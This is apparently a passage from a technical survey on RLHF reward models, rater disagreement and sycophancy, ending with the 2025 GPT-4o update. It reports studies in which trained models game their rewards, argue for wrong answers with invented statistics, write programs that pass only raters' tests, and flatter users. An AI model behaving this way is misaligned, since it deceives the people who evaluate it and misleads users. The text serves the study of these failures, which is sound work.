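More recent reward models still have exploitable errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each test paired a sound response with one altered to exploit a typical weakness. The models scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. Every model had at least one weak area, and in a category called "hedge stripping" one model chose the sound response only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

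Monitoring the policy may help developers notice when training has gone too far. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that the policy's hidden states differed clearly between overoptimized and normal responses, and its method feeds this information back to the reward model during training. The comparison it shows uses groups of only eight responses of each kind.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that used automated rewards instead of human comparisons. A 2-billion-parameter model that works with images and text earned steadily more reward while its answers became less correct. The researchers checked whether the supervised model had already behaved this way. Wrong answers with high rewards were especially common where reinforcement learning had raised the reward, which indicates that training was strengthening the bad behavior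 rather than merely failing to remove it.

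## Analyses of what comparison data contain

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, so researchers can examine the comparisons for signs of likely failures before training a policy. They can also measure what share of the raters' choices even the best model could predict.

### How often raters agree

Two people who compare the same pair of responses usually agree about three quarters of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured this agreement on summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues on InstructGPT's responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large comparison dataset with help from language models, had people label verified comparisons a second time.

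| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| Summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Summaries (training data) | Raters with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Training raters with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT | New raters with each other | 77% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | New labels with verified labels | 76% to 81% |

Small differences between these figures mean little. The margins of error for the first two rows overlap, and InstructGPT's new raters agreed with each other more often than the training raters did, although they hadn't taken the screening test. Agreement also depends on the raters' proficiency and the pairs they compare. On summaries, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters comparing two samples from the same RLHF policy to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs.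 When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which raters agree. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response, two random raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A perfect reward model always picks the response that most raters prefer, so it matches a random rater with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, they agree with each other 73% of the time, and a perfect reward model is 84% accurate. If they are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model is only 73% accurate. Every other pattern with the same agreement rate gives a limit between these two.

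InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. This was about as good as another rater, but could have been as much as 11 points below the limit. Stiennon and colleagues found evidence that the limit is above the lowest value in this range. When they took the most common choice of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which wouldn't happen if raters were evenly split on every pair they disagreed about. They still usually paid for one judgment per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Discarding the raters who agreed least with others didn't improve the reward model.

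People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers excluded such pairs when testing models.

### Why raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on two datasets that record each rater's judgment separately. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair divergent if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. The original public release of HelpSteer2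 left out pairs with high disagreement, so raters appear more unanimous in it than they were.

Three of the researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and recorded the apparent causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
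| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described the server's qualities, while the other acted as the server and waited for a command. Both readings are sensible, so a rater who picks the less popular one hasn't made a mistake. Choosing among these categories also takes judgment, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on which applied.

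Reward models didn't reflect this disagreement well. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings on a five-point scale, gave the two responses scores that differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on a winner, and still by 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained with this model would therefore get almost as much reward for a response that only some raters prefer as for one that everyone prefers. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores were better at recognizing pairs that raters disagreed on.

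### Naming what raters favor

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a three-step method for finding the features behind raters' choices without guessing them in advance.

To find how two responses differ, the researchers use an embedding model to turn each one into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract one list from the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns to reconstruct each difference from a few features, and here it used about four of its 32 features for each pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of some quality and negative if the second does.

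To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs of responses in which the feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The feature passes only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

**Relating them to choices.** For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimates its relationship to the raters' choices:

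$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted. Including $\ell$ separates the feature's relationship with winning from that of length.

The first two steps, which don't use the raters' choices, show what a dataset could measure, since raters can't express a preference about a quality that never differs between the two responses.

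Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as math problems. They measured prediction with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the features scored 0.700 and a reward model scored 0.716, so the features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They captured only 30% on Anthropic's conversations, and the average was 67%. A few nameable qualities therefore explain much of what a reward model learns from some datasets, but not all.

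This table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a response won when it had more of a feature than the other response. PRISM and Community Alignment are datasets designed to study differences between people.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's conversations | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
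| Anthropic's conversations | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit votes | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some preferences conflict between datasets. LMArena's visitors usually voted for the response that complied with a harmful request, while Anthropic's raters usually chose the one that didn't. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on Anthropic's conversations. Developers often combine such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mix may average the opposing preferences or learn something nobody intended.

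These links are correlations. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought Community Alignment's raters had probably rejected responses about sustainability because the topic had little to do with what users had asked. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model could still learn from the correlation to penalize the topic everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment. The features also describe responses without their prompts, so they can easily miss preferences that depend on the prompt, such as a preference for agreement with the user.

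There is some evidence that the features match raters' own reasons. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33% matched at least one of four inactive features chosen at random.

Movva and colleagues also took the 1,000 LMArena votes in which the feature for refusing harmful requests was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A small reward model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. After the swap it got 46.2%, and its scores in other areas stayed about the same. Only the labels differed, so the evidence is causal, but the experiment didn't train a policy. Swapping the same labels also changed leaderboard rankings based on these votes, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112 Elo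 points and passing Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Principles and expert components

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, recover written principles from raters' choices between responses. A language model proposes rules that could explain a given choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model applies each remaining rule to the data, and the rules that best reproduce the raters' choices form the final list.

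Because the list is written as instructions, a language model can use it to label new pairs. In one test, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of human comparisons, so that the worse response was always marked as preferred. They extracted principles from 65 reversed pairs and gave them to GPT-4o, which then matched 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, up from 27% without the principles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance. The result depends on whether the labeling model can follow principles that contradict its usual choices.

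Movva and colleagues compared the two methods using ten of their features and ten principles from each of five datasets. In regressions, 43 of the 50 features helped predict choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as creativity and clarity, and missed the preference for unsafe responses in the LMArena data. But 21 principles still added information when both sets were in one regression, so each method captured information that the other missed.

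Neither method can establish why a rater chose a response. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Class sizes or alphabetical order could explain the choice, though anyone would guess class sizes. The paper's method uses a language model to suggest plausible reasons, then estimates how much each one matters to a person. In experiments with about 900 people choosing between movies or between responses to moral dilemmas, this method predicted choices 7 to 8 percentage points better than using the same number of random factors.

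It did less well at describing chatbot responses. Fifteen named factors accounted for only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% to 17% for dilemmas, movies and wines. In the movie experiment, some participants could confirm or remove the model's guesses about their tastes. They preferred the summaries that used their corrections, but the corrections didn't improve predictions of their choices.

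Other researchers look for structure inside the reward model. A mixture-of-experts reward model has several scoring heads, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given prompt:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x, y)$$

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that with ordinary training the router gives all experts nearly equal weight, so the experts have no distinct roles. They added penalties to encourage the model to use few experts per prompt, use all experts equally often overall, and have the experts judge differently. On Reddit comparisons from four broad areas, including cooking and fiction, the penalties increased the share of prompts most strongly activating an expert that came from a single area from 61% to 85%. The reward model's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

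When the reward model was trained on a larger mixture of data, one expert specialized in competition math and another in requests for harmful or sexually explicit material. The experts differ in the kind of prompt they handle, whereas Movva and colleagues' features describe what raters like in a response. Researchers can observe how changing the router's weights affects the reward model's choices, which gives causal evidence about the model but not about the raters whose comparisons it was trained on.

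### Length and formatting

Raters often choose the longer response, but how often depends on the dataset. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", which matched 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, 58% on PRISM and 52% on AlpacaEval. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that choosing the response with more words predicts only 50.8% of choices in Community Alignment.

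Raters also disagree about length, even though they prefer longer responses on average. Length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples, so some raters often wanted the shorter response even when most wanted the longer one.

Researchers control for length in several ways. Before collecting comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose original summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Movva and colleagues included the difference in word count in their regression. When they left it out, features that mostly measured length appeared among the strongest. Such controls can remove more than the effect of length itself, because a longer summary may win by covering more of the post. A regression that attributes that win to length will understate the value of coverage.

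Formatting often has a larger effect. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched 73% of the choices on AlpacaEval and 72% on PRISM, although this rule applied to fewer than a fifth of the pairs in each. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Lists may make a travel plan easier to read, but a reward model trained on these choices could also favor them in a condolence letter.

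### Differences between people

PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each choice, so researchers can study whether people differ consistently. PRISM had about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, of whom 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of these conversations were about controversial subjects such as abortion and religion. Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants from five countries. Participants in both received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values.

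PRISM sampled each response independently from its 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as a luxury trip versus a cheap one. Because PRISM's responses rarely differed on some values, the dataset can't show much about how participants may have disagreed on them.

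In Community Alignment, people differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. The average effect of paragraphs on the regression's log-odds was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between people. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. They fitted a personal weight for this feature using up to 16 of a person's conversations, which raised AUC on that person's other choices by about 1%. The gain is small, but adjusting a chatbot's formatting to suit the user carries little risk, unlike adjusting its politics to match theirs.

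Eldagla and colleagues looked for broader personal preferences. Their reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

where $e$ is the hidden state of an existing reward model and $V$ contains a few directions in which responses can vary. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, while $\delta_u$ records how one user departs from them. If people have stable preferences of their own, including $\delta_u$ should improve predictions of choices that the model hasn't seen.

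Weights shared across people raised the accuracy of predicted choices on Community Alignment from 64% to 67%, but removing every personal term changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Restricting the test to people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. For new users, learning personal terms from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse. On PRISM, the reward fitted to a person predicted their choices no better than the reward fitted to a randomly chosen participant.

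The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. With 60 simulated users whose tastes often conflicted, personal rewards predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 52%. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that the method can't represent. PRISM also has little data per person, with a median of 15 test comparisons.

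Eldagla and colleagues also corrected an earlier, more encouraging result for LoRe, a method that learns personal weights. LoRe's public code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. After they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

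People may still want different things, even if these results show little sign of fixed personal preferences. A person may want a short answer to one question and a detailed one to the next, so people can disagree about particular responses without differing in a consistent way. Some of the disagreement also arises because people are inconsistent in their own judgments. The evidence so far supports adjusting a few well-chosen features, such as formatting, more than it supports learning a complete personal reward from ordinary comparisons.

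Wang and colleagues report much larger gains from personalization, but mostly under easier conditions. Adjusting the router of their specialized model with 50 examples raised accuracy by 26 points on a dataset where each preference follows a stated criterion, such as humor or scientific rigor. The gain was 2.5 points on a dataset of individual users' preferences.

### Who the raters are

The early raters were a small and unusual group. Of the 21 summary raters who answered Stiennon and colleagues' voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was over 60. About 85% had a university degree. InstructGPT's raters were similarly young and educated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reproduces a survey of them in which 47% were aged 25 to 34 and 37% had a master's degree.

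In Community Alignment, the effect of writing in paragraphs on people's choices differed by age, gender and education, and the effect of mentioning sustainability differed by country and politics. With thousands of participants, however, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to help predict any one person's choices.

Findeis and colleagues examined two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. One group had ranked Mistral 7B unusually high, and the other had ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. The extracted principles suggested that the first group liked concise responses and the second often wanted more detail. But these principles came from only 30 and 80 comparisons, with no separate data to test them on. Findeis and colleagues also warn that people could pick out such convenient explanations to support prejudice.

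Comparing whole datasets is even less informative about how groups of people differ. LMArena's visitors write their own prompts and choose whether to vote, while Anthropic paid its raters and told some of them to provoke harmful responses. The two groups' opposite preferences about refusals could come from the people, the instructions or the prompts. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show the same pairs to both groups under the same instructions.

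## Experiments on raters' errors and flattery

Comparison data record which response a rater chose, but not whether the rater noticed any mistakes in it. To find out, researchers can check the accuracy of responses separately and then show those responses to people.

### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Paid raters then marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample. The table leaves out refusals.

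| Tone | Responses with errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per tone, so their percentages are rough. Cautious responses were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

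In a separate experiment, one group of raters scored the overall quality of 900 responses and another group marked errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The error marks partly reflected the raters' general impression of a response. When raters saw a response next to the wrong prompt, they reported more factual errors in it, although its accuracy hadn't changed.

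### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favor a response because it agrees with the person who asked. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these labels predicted raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favored truthful responses.

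For a more direct test, they wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 responses that agreed with the user. Five raters, who had not written the prompts and couldn't look anything up, then compared that response with one that corrected the user and explained why. The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

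The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the agreeing response higher than the correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions, so it probably favored detailed, persuasive writing as well as agreement.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised writing that the user said they liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it already did both before reinforcement learning began, and best-of-N selection with the same reward model made another model repeat such mistakes less often.

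Agreement is often the right response, which complicates these results. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

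| User's claim | Anthropic's conversations | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Only Chatbot Arena's visitors favored agreement more strongly in the last row than in the second, so raters in general don't simply reward flattery. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could still learn a general preference for agreement from the many cases where the user was right.

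### Training that makes errors more convincing

Training may teach a policy to make the kinds of errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with PPO and then asked people to judge responses to 250 tasks of each kind, without telling them which came from the trained models.

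For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters tested a program with 2.4 simple inputs on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' judgments almost as well as those judgments did with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

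| | Change in approval | Wrong responses accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they measure how convincing its errors were.

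Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with plausible invented statistics. The programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the rater's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

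Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' responses, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which shows that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The conditions made errors easy to miss. Raters had three minutes per question, too little to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time or more expert raters would have prevented the effect. They did test an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flaws planted by other researchers, but it was little better than guessing on these unintended errors.

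### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so its average of $A$ is the reference model's average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Subtracting the original average gives

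$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

Here β is the penalty coefficient, whereas Shapira and colleagues use the symbol for its reciprocal. The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than corrections. Call these two averages $m_1$ and $m_0$. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the optimal policy agrees with probability

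$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses agree with the false belief, the other 80% correct it, and each agreeing response scores 1 point higher than every correction. At β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and correction has a weight of 0.8, so agreement's share rises to 40%. At β = 0.5, agreement's weight is 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and its share is 65%. If the reference model agreed 0.1% of the time, the share at β = 0.5 would be just 0.7%, so this effect is small for beliefs that the reference model reliably corrects.

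With a large β, the change in agreement is approximately $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the difference between the two groups' average scores. With a smaller β, rare high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose 20% of responses agree at first and each scores 1, while 5% of the corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. Agreement would rise to 22% at β = 5 but fall to 8% at β = 1. Similarly, a few agreeing responses with very high scores could raise agreement even if corrections scored higher on average.

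Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that only the order of the scores matters:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

$U$ is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given one. If every agreeing response outscored every correction, best-of-4 would raise agreement from 20% to 59%.

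The gap in scores comes from the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response, $y_1$, and a correction, $y_0$, reveal how raters weigh one against the other. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log-odds over such pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the difference between the groups' average scores equals $B$. In the example, a difference of 1 would mean that raters preferred agreement 73% of the time.

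The sign of $B$ doesn't depend only on how often agreement wins. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is −0.09, so agreeing responses get a slightly lower average score. If raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap and $B$ can have opposite signs, unless $B$ is large compared with the reward model's errors.

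To see how common such gaps are, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. They scored all the responses with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made another model agree with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

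The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The instruction to agree may also have made responses warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts contain no real error, such as one where the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The match between the score gaps and the direction of change is stronger evidence, because the researchers measured the gaps on responses from a different model.

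### How flattery affects users

Users may judge flattery differently from paid raters because the answer is about the users themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on conflicts between people. In one, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them wrong, and read a response that either supported or criticized their behavior. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot.

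Flattered participants were more convinced they had been right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined conflicts and 1.04 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the quality of the responses 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would therefore reward flattery. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so that experiment shows that flattery changed people's judgments, but not that it made them less accurate.

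*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* suggests that people penalize objectivity more than they reward extra flattery. In this 2026 study, users rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. An ordinary assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the flattering ones.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule, much as if they had seen only examples that confirmed their guesses.

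Warning users about flattery may help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs perfectly but talk to a flattering chatbot. Those who knew that the chatbot might flatter them became certain of something false much less often, but some still did. Real users may not be so good at discounting flattery, and some don't want to. In the posts about ChatGPT examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users complain that constant validation makes its feedback meaningless, while others value the validation as emotional support. OpenAI still considered flattery serious enough to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

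### Possible remedies

**Raters who did not write the prompt.** People who share a misconception may favor responses that agree with it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training will produce less sycophancy if one person writes the prompt and another compares the responses. They did not test this, and using a separate rater would help least with misconceptions that most people share. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, raters who had not written the prompts still sometimes chose the false response. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment also can't be due to who wrote the prompt, because people in both judged replies to their own messages.

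**A penalty on agreement.** Developers can subtract λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example, λ is 1 at any β, which cancels the score gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The paper proves that the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary optimum, in KL divergence, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. However, the penalty doesn't remove the original 20%. Developers need to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by selecting only favorable facts. The paper doesn't test its correction, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty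 reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

**Asking the reward model for truth.** Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The Claude 2 reward model then selected less sycophantic responses. Without the exchange, when it chose among 4,096 responses from a model told to agree with the user, about 75% of its choices for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have chosen sycophantic responses in only about 25% of cases, those in which the model had apparently written no truthful response.

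A language model can critique a response by pointing out possible errors for raters to check. This could help when raters lack time to check all of a long passage or complicated program. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance for raters had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, and named one exception, Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques. Wen and colleagues' own raters had no AI assistance, so their experiment didn't test whether critiques would have exposed the trained models' errors. A critique can also mislead a rater by objecting convincingly to something correct.

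Replacing raters with AI feedback doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy, which rose in Olmo 3 after DPO. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with language model judges whose criteria either emphasized or played down values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasizing these values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down. Some sycophancy also depends on what the model knows about the user. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, with no further training.

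### Changes in raters' own state

Raters' choices may also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material could change what people prefer. They replace the single hidden score with one that depends on the rater's state, $s$, so that the reward model learns from an average over states:

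$$\bar P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x, y_1 \mid s) - r(x, y_2 \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Suppose strained raters prefer a soothing response to a plain one 88% of the time, while other raters have no preference. If 30% of the judgments come from strained raters, the soothing response wins 61% of the time and its score is 0.47 higher. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would only measure this gap more precisely. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal the problem either, because the judgments of people who work under the same conditions may change in the same way.

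Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They propose auditing the responses of publicly available models for signs of the bias, such as unusually quick and intense emotional validation. A direct test would need records of workload, breaks and earlier exposure to disturbing content, which public comparison datasets usually lack. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label unsafe material, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary chatbot responses.

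## Evidence from deployed systems

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, which remain the most detailed public account of a deployed chatbot going wrong after training on human feedback.

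### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Four days after it began restoring the earlier model, the company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This account explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written principles and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

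Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Suppose an honest correction originally scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The correction still leads by 0.2 after any two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

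OpenAI also checked the combined model before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the behavior felt slightly off |
| A dedicated test for sycophancy | None |

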